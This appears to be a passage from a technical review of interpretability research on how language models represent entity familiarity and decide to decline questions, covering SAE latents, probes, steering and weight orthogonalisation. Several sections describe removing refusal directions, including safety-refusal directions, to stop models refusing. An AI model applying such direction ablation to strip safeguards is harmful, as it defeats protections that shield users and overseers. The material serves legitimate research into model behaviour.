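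The difference was much smaller on Brzezinka's graded dataset, where both methods were tested on the same real entities. A probe trained only to separate real from fabricated names had an AUROC of 0.764 for ranking entities that Bielik-11B mostly got wrong above those it mostly got right, compared with 0.805 for semantic entropy. The probe scored 0.722 in PLLuM-12B and 0.914 in Qwen3-14B, but Qwen was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 entities. The probe's score of 0.409 in Gemma-4-12B is not very informative because the grader usually marked refusals as correct.

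These results are consistent with one another if familiarity and correctness are related but different. Across entities of all levels of popularity, a familiarity signal predicts errors because models know little about the least popular ones. Among celebrities, every name is familiar, so the signal barely varies and cannot explain why the model gets one career right and another wrong.

Popularity does not seem to fully explain the link between familiarity scores and errors. After controlling for page views and domain, Brzezinka's familiarity score still helped to predict errors in Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001), although the Qwen result again depends on very few right answers. He also claims that the Bielik probe is better than page views alone at choosing which questions the model should answer. However, he reports a higher average error rate for the probe (0.662) than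 for page views (0.606), which contradicts the claim unless he swapped the figures.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports a correlation of 0.62 between how often a country occurs in training text and its size. A model could therefore often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the more familiar one, without knowing much about either.

### A latent that predicts wrong answers

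Ferrando and colleagues also searched directly for latents that distinguish right from wrong answers. They used Gemma 2B IT, an 18-layer chat model from the first Gemma generation, not the chat version of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. An SAE trained on the chat model itself was publicly available for layer 13.

They asked it about their entities, removed every question it refused to answer, and sorted the remaining answers into right and wrong. They left out basketball players because the model declined almost all questions about them. They then read the SAE's activations at the word "model", which the chat format places after the user's question and just before the answer. For each latent, they calculated a t-statistic, which compares the difference between its average activations to the uncertainty in those averages:

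t = (mean for right answers − mean for wrong answers) / √(s²_right/n_right + s²_wrong/n_wrong)

Here s² is the variance of the activations and n is the number of answers. They ranked each latent by its weakest result across the entity types, as in the search for known-entity latents.

On held-out questions, the top latent had an AUROC of 0.732. The latent is useful, but a detector based on it would miss many errors or raise many false alarms. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in Gemma 2 9B IT.

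This "unknown" latent differs from the unknown-entity latents. In web text, it activates most strongly on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a shooting "for reasons unknown". It also makes the model more likely to produce words related to not knowing. It seems to represent the general idea that information is unavailable, which a chat model could apply to its own answer.

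The latent's AUROC of 0.73 for predicting errors does not show how much information it adds beyond familiarity. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones were about unfamiliar entities. A latent that perfectly detected only unfamiliarity would then have an AUROC of (1 + 0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.70, so familiarity alone could produce a value near 0.73. Ferrando and colleagues plot errors about known and unknown entities separately, which is the right comparison for this question, but the 0.73 combines the two groups.

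### Labels and tokens

The studies differ in what they mean by "known" and in where they look for it.

| Signal | What separates the two groups | Token at which researchers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Known-entity and unknown-entity latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | Correct answers to a short quiz about the entity | Last token of the name |
| Probes and concentration measures in Bielik | Fame, or whether the entity exists | Last token of the question |
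| "Unknown" latent in Gemma 2B IT | Whether the answer to this question is correct | The word "model", just before the answer |

The same person can be labelled differently depending on the grading method. If Bielik gave an athlete's birthplace and team correctly but invented a medal, the athlete would count as known in a quiz like Ferrando and colleagues', while the answer would count as a failure under Brzezinka's strict grading.

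The choice of token also limits what a signal can measure. Attention may have moved the entity's attributes to the end of the question, so a probe there could detect that the model has found an answer, not just that it recognises the name. Brzezinka recorded the Bielik activations at both the name and the end of the question and found slightly better separation at the name, so his signal does not depend on later processing.

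When a film's title comes before the attribute, a latent's activation at the title is the same for every attribute, so it cannot predict that the model will get the director right and the running time wrong. It can show at most how much the model tends to know about the film. A latent's activation just before the answer could also reflect which fact the user wants.

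## Do latents found in a base model still work in its chat model?

Ferrando and colleagues searched for their latents in base models, but declining to answer for lack of information is mostly something chat models do. Chat training changes the model's weights but not the SAEs. Whether a latent still works after chat training depends on what counts as working.

| Sense | Question | Result in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B |
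|---|---|---|
| Separation | Does the latent still distinguish known from unknown entities? | AUROC of 0.874 (known-entity latent) and 0.745 (unknown-entity latent) |
| Reconstruction | Can the SAE still rebuild the model's vectors? | Almost as well as in the base model |
| Effect | Does changing the direction still change the answers? | Strong steering brings refusals close to 100% |

A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. It could still detect unfamiliar names in a chat model whose later layers don't use its direction. Its direction could also trigger refusals even if its activation no longer depended on the name. An SAE could reconstruct most vectors well but fail on the few tokens where this latent should fire.

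### Separation

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* measured how well the published pair of latents separates known from unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B IT, using 800 entities from the test set. The AUROCs, averaged over the four entity types, were 0.874 and 0.745. If each latent were simply on or off, these AUROCs would correspond to separation scores of about 0.75 and 0.49. The original search for the latents used only the training set, so luck in that search can't have inflated these results.

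Both latents therefore still carry information about the entity. It is unclear how much chat training weakened them, if at all, without the same measurement in the base model. Some labels may also be wrong for the chat model, because they describe which facts the base model got right, and chat training may have changed which facts the model can produce. Wrong labels would lower the scores.

The unknown-entity latent is clearly the worse detector of the two but has by far the larger effect on refusals. This is possible because detection uses the latent's activation, which the encoder computes, while steering uses its decoder direction.

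### Reconstruction

Researchers usually test an SAE's reconstruction by replacing each vector x at one layer with the SAE's approximation x̂, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) spliced Gemma Scope SAEs into the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The study used the chat model because it answered the biology test questions better, but Gemma Scope had SAEs only for the base model. On 409,000 tokens of web text, splicing raised the loss by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model.

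The difference is less than 3%, so the SAEs transfer well, but they are not very accurate in either model. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual, a loss increase of this size multiplies the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) by about 2.4.

This average is also a poor measure of any single latent. Suppose the unknown-entity latent had stopped firing, and this raised the loss by 1.0 on every token where it should have fired. It fires on about 0.5% of web text, so the average loss would rise by only 0.005, much less than the 0.023 difference between the two models.

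How well a base model's SAEs work on its chat version varies between models. SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also reconstruct the chat versions' activations well, except on a few tokens whose vectors are unusually long. SAEs transfer poorly in the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights changed more than usual during chat training. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem by using an SAE trained on the chat version to look for the "unknown" latent in that model.

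Other kinds of further training can have similar effects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project, tested base-model SAEs on a Gemma 2B finetuned on code and a Mistral 7B finetuned on mathematics. Their performance fell considerably in Gemma and much less in Mistral. Even so, some individual latents seemed to transfer in Gemma, which is another reason not to judge a latent by its SAE's overall accuracy.

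### Steering the chat model towards refusal

To test the third sense, Ferrando and colleagues turned their sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and asked Gemma 2 2B IT 100 questions about unknown entities from the test set. They counted *knowledge refusals*, in which the model declines because it lacks information or access to a database rather than because the request is unsafe. They detected these refusals by searching the answers for common phrases, such as one about having no access to real-time information.

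They then steered with one latent at a time, using strengths (α) between 400 and 550, at the last token of the name and the tokens after it that close the instruction.

Without steering, the model declined some of the questions. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to nearly 100% for every type of entity, while steering with the known-entity latent lowered them slightly. In one example, the unknown-entity latent made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. In another, the known-entity latent made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, who does not exist.

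*Does the Model Use the Feature?* repeated the experiment with 400 questions about unknown entities, at a strength of 400. Refusals rose from 33% to 79%, an increase of 46 points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). This confirms the effect, though it was slightly less complete than in the original. The strength was at the bottom of the original range, and the two studies counted refusals differently. The replication used a language model to classify the answers. This method can detect refusals in unusual words that a list of phrases would miss, and can exclude answers that contain a refusal phrase but go on to give a birthplace.

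### How strong is a strength of 400?

Ferrando and colleagues note that their strengths are about twice the length (the norm) of the residual-stream vector itself. Suppose that a vector has length n and no component along the latent's direction d, and that d has length 1. After steering, the new length is

√(n² + (2n)²) = √5 × n ≈ 2.24n

and the added direction accounts for 4/5 of the squared length. Every later sublayer rescales the vector to a standard length before reading it, so everything that the model had worked out about the name shrinks to about 45% of its former size. The model receives a very strong signal that the name is unknown and also a much fainter version of everything else.

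The loss of other information could by itself make the model decline to answer, so Ferrando and colleagues repeated the steering with ten random latents from the same layer, at the same strength, as a control. A random latent obscures the rest of the vector just as much, so the comparison shows how much of the unknown-entity latent's effect depends on its direction.

But ten random latents are a small sample from a dictionary of about 16,000. If 5% of the latents could trigger refusals when pushed this hard, there would be about 800 of them, yet a random sample of ten would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none. The control can therefore show that most latents don't have this effect, but not that the unknown-entity latent is special. A more demanding control would use latents that fire on names without distinguishing known from unknown entities, or latents for misspellings and rare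 words.

The choice of tokens also matters. The unknown-entity latent normally responds to names, but the steering also adds the latent's direction to the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's. Chat training changes much of what happens at these template tokens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, ran the upper layers of Gemma 2 2B IT on vectors taken from the base model. Using the chat model's own vectors at the template tokens alone removed about half of the resulting error in the first few words of the reply.

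Part of the steering effect may therefore come from tokens just before the answer and have little to do with how the model represents the name. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* found that an equally high activation at the name alone raised refusals by only 12 points, and that an activation within the latent's normal range barely changed them.

### One question at thirteen strengths

Ferrando and colleagues also show Gemma 2 2B IT's answers to one question about where the unknown player Leo Barnhorst was born, at steering strengths from 0 to 1,200. They do not name the latent in the table, but the refusals suggest that it is the unknown-entity latent.

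| Strength α | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Declines: no access to real-time information |
| 400 | Declines: found no information about the player |
| 500 | Takes the question to be about Leo Barnhorst, a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Declines: can't give details of the birthplace |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
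| 800, 900 and 1,000 | Takes the question to be about "Leo Barnhart", a professional soccer player |
| 1,100 | Connects "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |
| 1,200 | A meaningless fragment, then declines: no access to real-time information |

At first the answers change in a sensible order, as the model names a city, then only a country, and then declines. But the answer at strength 500 contains no refusal, although 500 is within the range that Ferrando and colleagues chose for their main experiment. From 800 to 1,100 the model neither declines nor gives a birthplace. Five of the thirteen answers clearly decline, and they are spread between 200 and 1,200. If the latent simply controlled the model's uncertainty, the model should have kept declining at higher strengths.

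The steering acts on the last token of the name, which probably belongs to the end of the surname. The change from "Barnhorst" to "Barnhart" suggests that strong enough steering may erase information about the letters in that token, leading the model to substitute a more common surname. If so, the later answers result from misreading the question, not from a change in how certain the model is about the player.

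The first refusal comes at strength 200, where the added vector is already roughly as large as the whole residual-stream vector. The table covers only one question, and the responses could change at other strengths for another player, so it is better evidence that the effect is irregular than that any particular strength is a threshold.

### Removing the direction from the weights

Steering adds something that may never occur naturally. Ferrando and colleagues also did the opposite and removed the unknown-entity latent's direction from the model. They borrowed the method, *weight orthogonalisation*, from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied refusals of harmful requests in 13 chat models. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the new version is

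W_new = W − W·dᵀ·d

where d is a row vector of length 1. The product W·dᵀ gives the amount that each row of W writes along d, and multiplying by d turns these amounts back into vectors to subtract. For example, with d = (0, 1):

| | Row of W | Amount along d | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Second row | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 0) |

After this change, no layer can write anything along d for any token. The rest of the model stays the same.

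Removing the unknown-entity direction from Gemma 2 2B IT greatly reduced refusals. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the direction plays a "crucial role" in knowledge refusal. This is better evidence than the steering, because removal doesn't push activations beyond their normal range.

Still, the method removes everything written along d at every token, including contributions from other latents whose directions partly overlap with it. A signal at the end of the prompt that helps start a refusal could lie partly along d yet have nothing to do with recognising names. The large drop therefore shows that something along d contributes to refusals, but not that it is the latent's activation at the name.

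### Weaker effects in two other models

Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns with smaller effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version of Llama already declines most of the questions about unknown entities, so steering can't increase refusals much. For this reason, they also tested steering on known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals, and orthogonalising the weights lowered them.

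Steering with the known-entity latent did not lower refusals in Llama at all. Llama already declined most questions, so a low starting rate can't explain this. In Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of steering lowered refusals only slightly, although the replication's starting rate of 33% also left some room for a larger drop.

If the chat models decide whether to answer based only on whether an entity is known, then a strong "known" signal should make them answer. The result could still be consistent with that idea. The unknown-entity latent is separate and may stay active while the known-entity latent goes up, and the model may give more weight to signs that it lacks information. But the imbalance also fits a simpler explanation, that trained refusals are easier to trigger than to suppress.

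### Did chat training reuse an existing mechanism?

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training has "repurposed this existing mechanism". On this view, the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training taught it to decline questions about the unfamiliar ones. Chat training would then have less to learn. Their other results offer some support, since steering with the latents in ordinary sentences changes how much later attention heads attend to the name, so the latents affect more than refusals.

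The latents still separate known from unknown entities in the chat model, but this is only weak evidence that chat training made use of them. If the two models' vectors are similar enough for an SAE to transfer, most of its latents will still work whether or not chat training used them. For example, a latent that detects French text in the base model probably still detects it in the chat model.

The rival explanation is that chat training created a refusal behavior that steering along many directions can trigger if the steering is strong enough. Research on safety refusals makes this plausible. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls the refusal of harmful requests, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies four distinct directions that each produce refusals, in different styles. If refusals due to lack of knowledge work similarly, a base-model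 latent might only need to point slightly towards one such direction to trigger them.

The two kinds of intervention help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that the chat model has its own refusal direction r, of length 1, and that c is the cosine of the angle between r and the latent's direction d. Steering with strength α then pushes the model by αc along r. Orthogonalisation leaves a share of 1 − c² of any signal that the model writes along r. The following figures are only illustrative:

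| Overlap c | Push along r when α = 400 | Share of the refusal signal left after orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 120 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 75% |

An accidental overlap of 0.1 can explain why steering works, because steering could have a considerable effect even with a small overlap. But orthogonalisation would hardly change anything if the overlap were that small, so it doesn't explain why refusals fell so much. This is evidence for some real connection between the latent's direction and refusals in Gemma 2 2B.

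A larger overlap is harder to rule out. Losing a quarter of the signal might be enough to turn many borderline refusals into answers. A large overlap is unlikely to be pure coincidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. But it could arise without entity recognition if both directions had a component for something more general, such as missing information.

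The steering results were also better controlled than the orthogonalisation results. Ferrando and colleagues compared steering against ten random latents, but they describe no orthogonalised model with a random direction removed. Removing one random direction would probably do little, so a more useful comparison would remove the directions of other latents that fire on names.

### Refusals in base models

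Refusal also seems to come from chat training, but base models already do it to some extent, which makes the idea of reuse more plausible. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. They refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the refusals were not just a general failure to follow instructions.

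They then computed a refusal direction for each model from the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction to the base model made it refuse more often, and removing that direction almost stopped its refusals. The base model therefore already used much the same direction as the chat model, and chat training appears to have strengthened it.

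LLaMA 1 7B differed in that removing a refusal direction did not stop refusals, although adding one still produced them. The base model's direction often led to what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or isn't capable of it. This is closer to a knowledge refusal than to a safety refusal, although the requests were harmful and the model may have had no trouble understanding them.

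The Qwen and Gemma base models were trained after ChatGPT's release, so they may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pretraining text. LLaMA 1's training text predates ChatGPT, and the model also refused about half of the requests, so leaked conversations can't be the whole explanation. According to a comment under the post, Pythia 12B, which has a public training set, refused 13%.

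For entity latents, this evidence is all by analogy. Kissane and colleagues studied harmful requests, where a model has to recognise danger rather than its own ignorance. A matching experiment would prompt a base model with questions about known and unknown entities in a chat format, and count how often it says that it doesn't know. If it already declined more often for unknown entities, and steering with the unknown-entity latent increased this, the link from the latent to refusal would exist before chat training. If the same steering produced refusals only in the chat model, chat training must have created or greatly strengthened the link. The original experiment steered towards refusal only in chat models, so it can't distinguish these cases.

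### Latents that are specific to the chat model

Chat training can also reuse what the base model learned while adding something new. Minder and colleagues looked for what it adds to Gemma 2 2B using a *crosscoder*, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary of latents for two models. Each latent has a single activation but two directions, one to reconstruct the base model's vector and one to reconstruct the chat model's. They trained the crosscoder on layer 13, which also contains the published known-entity latent.

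The lengths of the two directions show which model needs the latent:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0.5 if the two models' directions are equally long, 1 if the base model's direction has zero length, and 0 if the chat model's does. Minder and colleagues call latents with Δ above 0.9 *chat-only*.

The measure can wrongly mark a latent as chat-only. In the original type of crosscoder, the training penalty can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even when the base model represents the same concept. A latent can also look chat-only because other latents represent its concept in the base model. Most of the 3,176 latents marked as chat-only in one such crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. Enforcing sparsity differently, by keeping only the strongest latents across a batch of texts, largely solved the problem.

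The remaining chat-only latents include several for different reasons to refuse, one for false statements by the user, and others for missing information and "knowledge boundaries". So knowledge refusal in the chat model probably involves more than a direction inherited from the base model. The chat-specific latents also affect the output considerably. Minder and colleagues took a set of 3,176 latents, added the most chat-specific half to the base model's vectors, and ran the chat model's upper layers on the result. This reduced the difference between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones by 50% over the first few words, compared with 6% when they added the other half.

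The older latents may detect an unfamiliar name, and newer ones may then cause the model to decline to answer. The crosscoder results neither confirm nor rule this out. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents and left the shared ones, where an inherited entity latent should appear, largely unexplored. They also say that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires in different situations, so the knowledge-boundary latent could be either.

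Searching for entity latents directly in a chat model would give a clearer comparison, but little such work has been published. When Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on chat models, they read the activations just before the answer and looked for signs of an error, so they could not tell whether a separate entity latent existed at the name. The "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come from a dictionary trained on a chat model, but Anthropic has not published a matching analysis of the base model, so these features could predate chat training or result from it.

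## Does the model itself use these latents?

Steering with the unknown-entity latent makes the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question, but that doesn't mean the model relies on the latent when nobody is steering it. A toy example shows the difference. Suppose a chat model declines to answer whenever

0.05 × a + v > 10

where a is the latent's activation, which lies between 0 and 20 on ordinary prompts, and v is the combined effect of everything else, which lies between 0 and 15. The latent then contributes at most 1, so v decides almost every case. Steering that raises a to 400 contributes 20, and the model declines every question whatever the value of v. The steering works because the model does read the latent, yet the latent explains almost none of the model's ordinary refusals.

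### What each kind of test can show

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* separates four claims about a feature. For the unknown-entity latent, they are:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Association: the latent is more active on unknown entities | Compare its activations on new entities |
| Control: changing the latent changes refusals | Steer the model |
| Sufficiency: the latent's normal value on an unknown entity is enough to cause refusals | Copy that value into a question about a known entity |
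| Use: the model's own refusals depend on the latent | Copy the value from a known entity into a question about an unknown one |

Ablation is closer to a test of use than steering is, because it takes something away from the model's own computation. But it can miss a signal that has a backup. Suppose a model has two signals that a name is unfamiliar, A and B, and consider two possible rules for declining:

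| Rule | Add A when both signals are off | Remove A when both signals are on |
|---|---|---|
| Decline if A or B is on | Starts declining | Still declines |
| Decline only if A and B are both on | Still answers | Stops declining |

The model uses A under both rules, but each intervention reveals this under only one of them. A weak effect from adding or removing a signal therefore does not prove that the model ignores it.

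Random controls address a different problem, which is whether an effect depends on the latent's direction or only on the size of the change.

For ablation, however, random latents are often too weak a baseline, because most SAE latents are inactive on any given token and removing an inactive latent changes nothing.

Random latents can also be a weak baseline for steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected the 300 latents in each SAE whose activations differed most on a contrast related to refusal, then discarded those with too little effect on the output. Between 75 and 300 remained, depending on the model and SAE, including all 300 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The threshold was low, but the result suggests that many latents can influence refusals, so a latent that has more effect than ten random ones isn't necessarily the one the model relies on.

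### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 18 promotes tokens such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

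The latents could contribute to this difference. A head's attention to a token depends on the match between a query q, computed where the head is writing, and a key, computed from the token's vector x. If we ignore the rescaling before each sublayer, steering changes the match from

q·(xW_K) to q·(xW_K) + α × q·(dW_K)

where W_K is the matrix that produces keys and d is the latent's direction. The sign of q·(dW_K) determines whether the head attends to the name more or less than before.

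Ferrando and colleagues steered with the known-entity latent on unknown entities and with the unknown-entity latent on known ones. They steered at the last token of the name, with a strength of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. Using 100 prompts, they compared the average change in attention across the later heads with the change from each of ten random latents in the same layer. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the entity latent produced a significantly larger change in the expected direction.

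| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

One significant comparison in 10 is little better than chance, since at the usual 5% level an average of 0.5 in 10 would be significant by luck. For the second-ranked unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B, 9 of 10 were significant. This suggests that the 9B model has the same kind of connection, but that the search's top latent is not the best place to find it.

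These counts are weaker evidence than ten separate successes would be, because all ten comparisons for a latent reuse that latent's results. They also don't measure the size of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a strength of 100 is roughly half the length of the residual-stream vector. This is much weaker than the steering that produced refusals, but still a large addition.

The experiment nevertheless offers a plausible route from the latents to the model's answers, which the refusal results do not. If the unknown-entity latent reduces attention to a name, fewer of the entity's attributes reach the end of the prompt. It is uncertain how much of the natural difference in attention between known and unknown names comes from the latents, because the names differ in many other ways, any of which could also affect the keys.

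### Asking the model whether it knows the name

A model might use a familiarity signal when it recalls facts but not when it describes its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with the question "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", filling in different entities. They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference determines the odds:

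P(Yes) / P(No) = e^(logit difference)

Even without steering, Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" for unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly increased this preference, while steering with the unknown-entity latent on known entities reduced the preference for "Yes". Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern.

A shift in logits may not change the answer. If the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits fell from 3 to 2, for example, the probability of "Yes" would fall only from 95% to 88%, counting just these two answers. Ferrando and colleagues describe the known-entity latent's effect as slight. The model's original bias toward "Yes" is also a problem for the idea that it uses these latents to answer questions about its knowledge. The unknown-entity latent activates on many unfamiliar names, but the model still tends to answer that it knows them.

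### Steering Gemma-4 along a familiarity direction

The most dramatic steering results come from a newer model and a direction found without an SAE. Brzezinka studied Gemma-4-12B with the famous, obscure and invented athletes from his first Polish dataset, 42 of each. At the last token of the question in layer 30, he computed the difference of means between the famous athletes and the other two groups combined. He then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction d and added it while the model wrote its answer:

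h → h + α × rms(h) × d

Here rms(h) is the length of the vector h divided by the square root of 3,840, the number of entries in h. A strength of 24 adds a vector about 39% as long as h, and a strength of 8 about 13%. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the original to produce refusals.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Refusals after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 100% (α = −24, towards unfamiliar) |
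| Obscure | 81% | 0% (α = +8, towards familiar) |
| Invented | 64% | 0% (α = +8, towards familiar) |

Refusals changed steadily with strength. For obscure and invented athletes combined, refusals fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. The results were almost the same when Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete rather than always taking the most likely next token.

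As a control, he tried three random directions of the same length. They never produced a refusal in Polish, but at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every output from them was empty, repetitive, in the wrong language or a jumble of tokens. The model was too impaired to write a refusal, which limits what the comparison can show. The control does show that the familiarity direction is unusual, since it changed refusals without visibly damaging the text, but not that other meaningful directions, such as one for invented names, would have no effect on refusals.

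The damage also makes it harder to judge whether 13% is a small push. In some models, a few entries account for much of a vector's length. If that is true here, a push 13% as long as the original vector could still overwhelm the other entries.

Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, which could exaggerate its effect. To check this, he computed the direction from a subset of the athletes and used it to classify the others. The AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.802 for the athletes used to compute the direction, so the direction doesn't depend much on the particular names. He checked only detection this way and did not repeat the steering on new athletes.

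A more serious limitation is that Brzezinka steered at every position, including the words of the answer as the model wrote them, whereas the familiarity signal a model forms while reading a question acts only through the question's positions. He acknowledges this and concludes only that the direction can strongly change refusals, without claiming that the model's natural signal causes them.

In his own measurements, an activation measure of familiarity predicted which famous athletes the model would decline to discuss, with an AUROC of 0.955. This is consistent with the model using familiarity, although it declined to discuss only a few of these athletes. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, with intervals that included 0.5, the chance level. Yet steering along the familiarity direction eliminated refusals in those groups too. A direction can evidently control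 a behaviour even where its natural variation explains little of that behaviour.

Brzezinka also computed a direction in layer 44 from the difference between obscure or invented athletes that the model declined to discuss and those that it did not. Pushing away from refusal along this direction cut refusals from 73% to 36%. Pushing towards refusal had little effect, and none on famous athletes. This direction is nearly orthogonal to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14), so the two are distinct. Brzezinka suggests that the model represents familiarity in its middle layers and decides in later layers whether to abstain. That order is plausible, but showing that the familiarity signal feeds into the decision would require blocking the path between them.

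### Giving the latents their natural values

To find out whether the model uses a signal, a researcher needs to change the signal by amounts that occur naturally. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* did this with Ferrando and colleagues' two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. In one experiment, on 400 questions about unknown entities, it set the unknown-entity latent at the entity's name to about the 95th percentile of its normal activations. Refusals rose by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), compared with 12 points at the much higher activation that steering produces.

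Raising the latent's activation by 1 required adding about 3.5 times its direction, because its encoder weights align only partly with that direction. The SAE's decoder would add the direction only once, so the size of the added vector doesn't explain the weak effect. But the latent may already have been fairly active for many of these unknown entities, leaving less room to increase it.

A second experiment avoided this problem by swapping the latent's values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each pairing a known entity with an unknown one. Without any swaps, the model declined 41 more questions about unknown entities than about known ones. If the latent were sufficient to produce this difference, copying its value from each unknown entity to its known partner would add 41 refusals. If the difference depended entirely on the latent, copying the value from each known entity to its unknown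 partner would remove 41 refusals.

| Signal exchanged | Extra refusals for known entities | Fewer refusals for unknown entities |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 5 (12% of 41) | 3 (7%) |
| Known-entity latent | 2 (5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Difference-of-means direction | 11 (27%) | 25 (61%) |

The counts here are calculated from the shares the study reports. None of the four effects for the latents is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the test is too small to show that they are zero. A roughly symmetrical interval that includes zero must extend to at least twice the estimate, so the known-entity latent could still account for about 39% of the difference. The data are stronger evidence against either latent accounting for most of the known–unknown difference at this token than against either playing a modest role.

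Two positive results show that the method can detect natural effects. Setting a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on refused prompts, at one token, raised refusals by 29 points. In Pythia 70M, a very small language model, swapping the values of 147 SAE latents between singular and plural subjects transferred about 95% of the model's preference for the matching verb. So SAE latents can pass such tests, at least as a large set and for a simple grammatical choice.

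Tests on the refusal direction also showed that removing a signal at one token can understate its effect. Doing so lowered refusals by only 6 points, while ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The same difference in scope could explain why orthogonalising the weights against the unknown-entity direction lowered refusals sharply, while removing the latent's value at the name eliminated only 7% of the difference.

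The study also tested whether the known-entity latent affects accuracy. It compared the model's answers about the same entity under a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval upper bound of 1.6 points.

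This is a clear negative result, but it concerns a demanding claim. A familiarity signal contains no facts about a game's genre, so if the model doesn't retrieve those facts from the abbreviation, marking it as familiar can't supply them. The latent could still help the model decide whether to use facts already present in the vector.

### Ablating 200 latents at once

A single latent might fail these tests because the model spreads its familiarity signal over many. Vicentino tested both possibilities in Qwen3.6-27B. Steering with a single latent had no effect on *refusal calibration*, which is how well a model's refusals match what it doesn't know. He then ablated the top 200 latents together and compared the effect with that of ablating random sets of 200:

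z = (effect of the chosen set − average effect of random sets) / standard deviation across random sets

The result was between 4 and 8 standard deviations, far too large for chance, so he seemed to have found latents that controlled calibration. He then had Claude grade the answers to questions about known entities.

| Answers about known entities | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
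| Right | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Other, including any refusals | 30% | 23% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. The ablation made the model invent more answers and stop giving correct ones.

Significance was misleading here because it measures how unusual an effect is, not whether it is the desired one. Suppose that random sets of latents change the share of questions a model answers by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the chosen set raises it by 6 points. Then z is 6, whether the extra answers are all correct or all invented. The random control correctly showed that these 200 latents had an unusual effect, but finding out whether the extra answers were correct required checking them.

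Vicentino concludes that the intervention identifies a circuit for inducing hallucinations. That may be too specific, because the ablation could also have damaged the model's ability to recall facts, leaving it to guess. The model was also right only 8% of the time about "known" entities before the ablation, so its accuracy had little room to fall. If there were about 50 questions, as the intervals for his detectors suggest, the fall from 8% to 0% would be only four answers.

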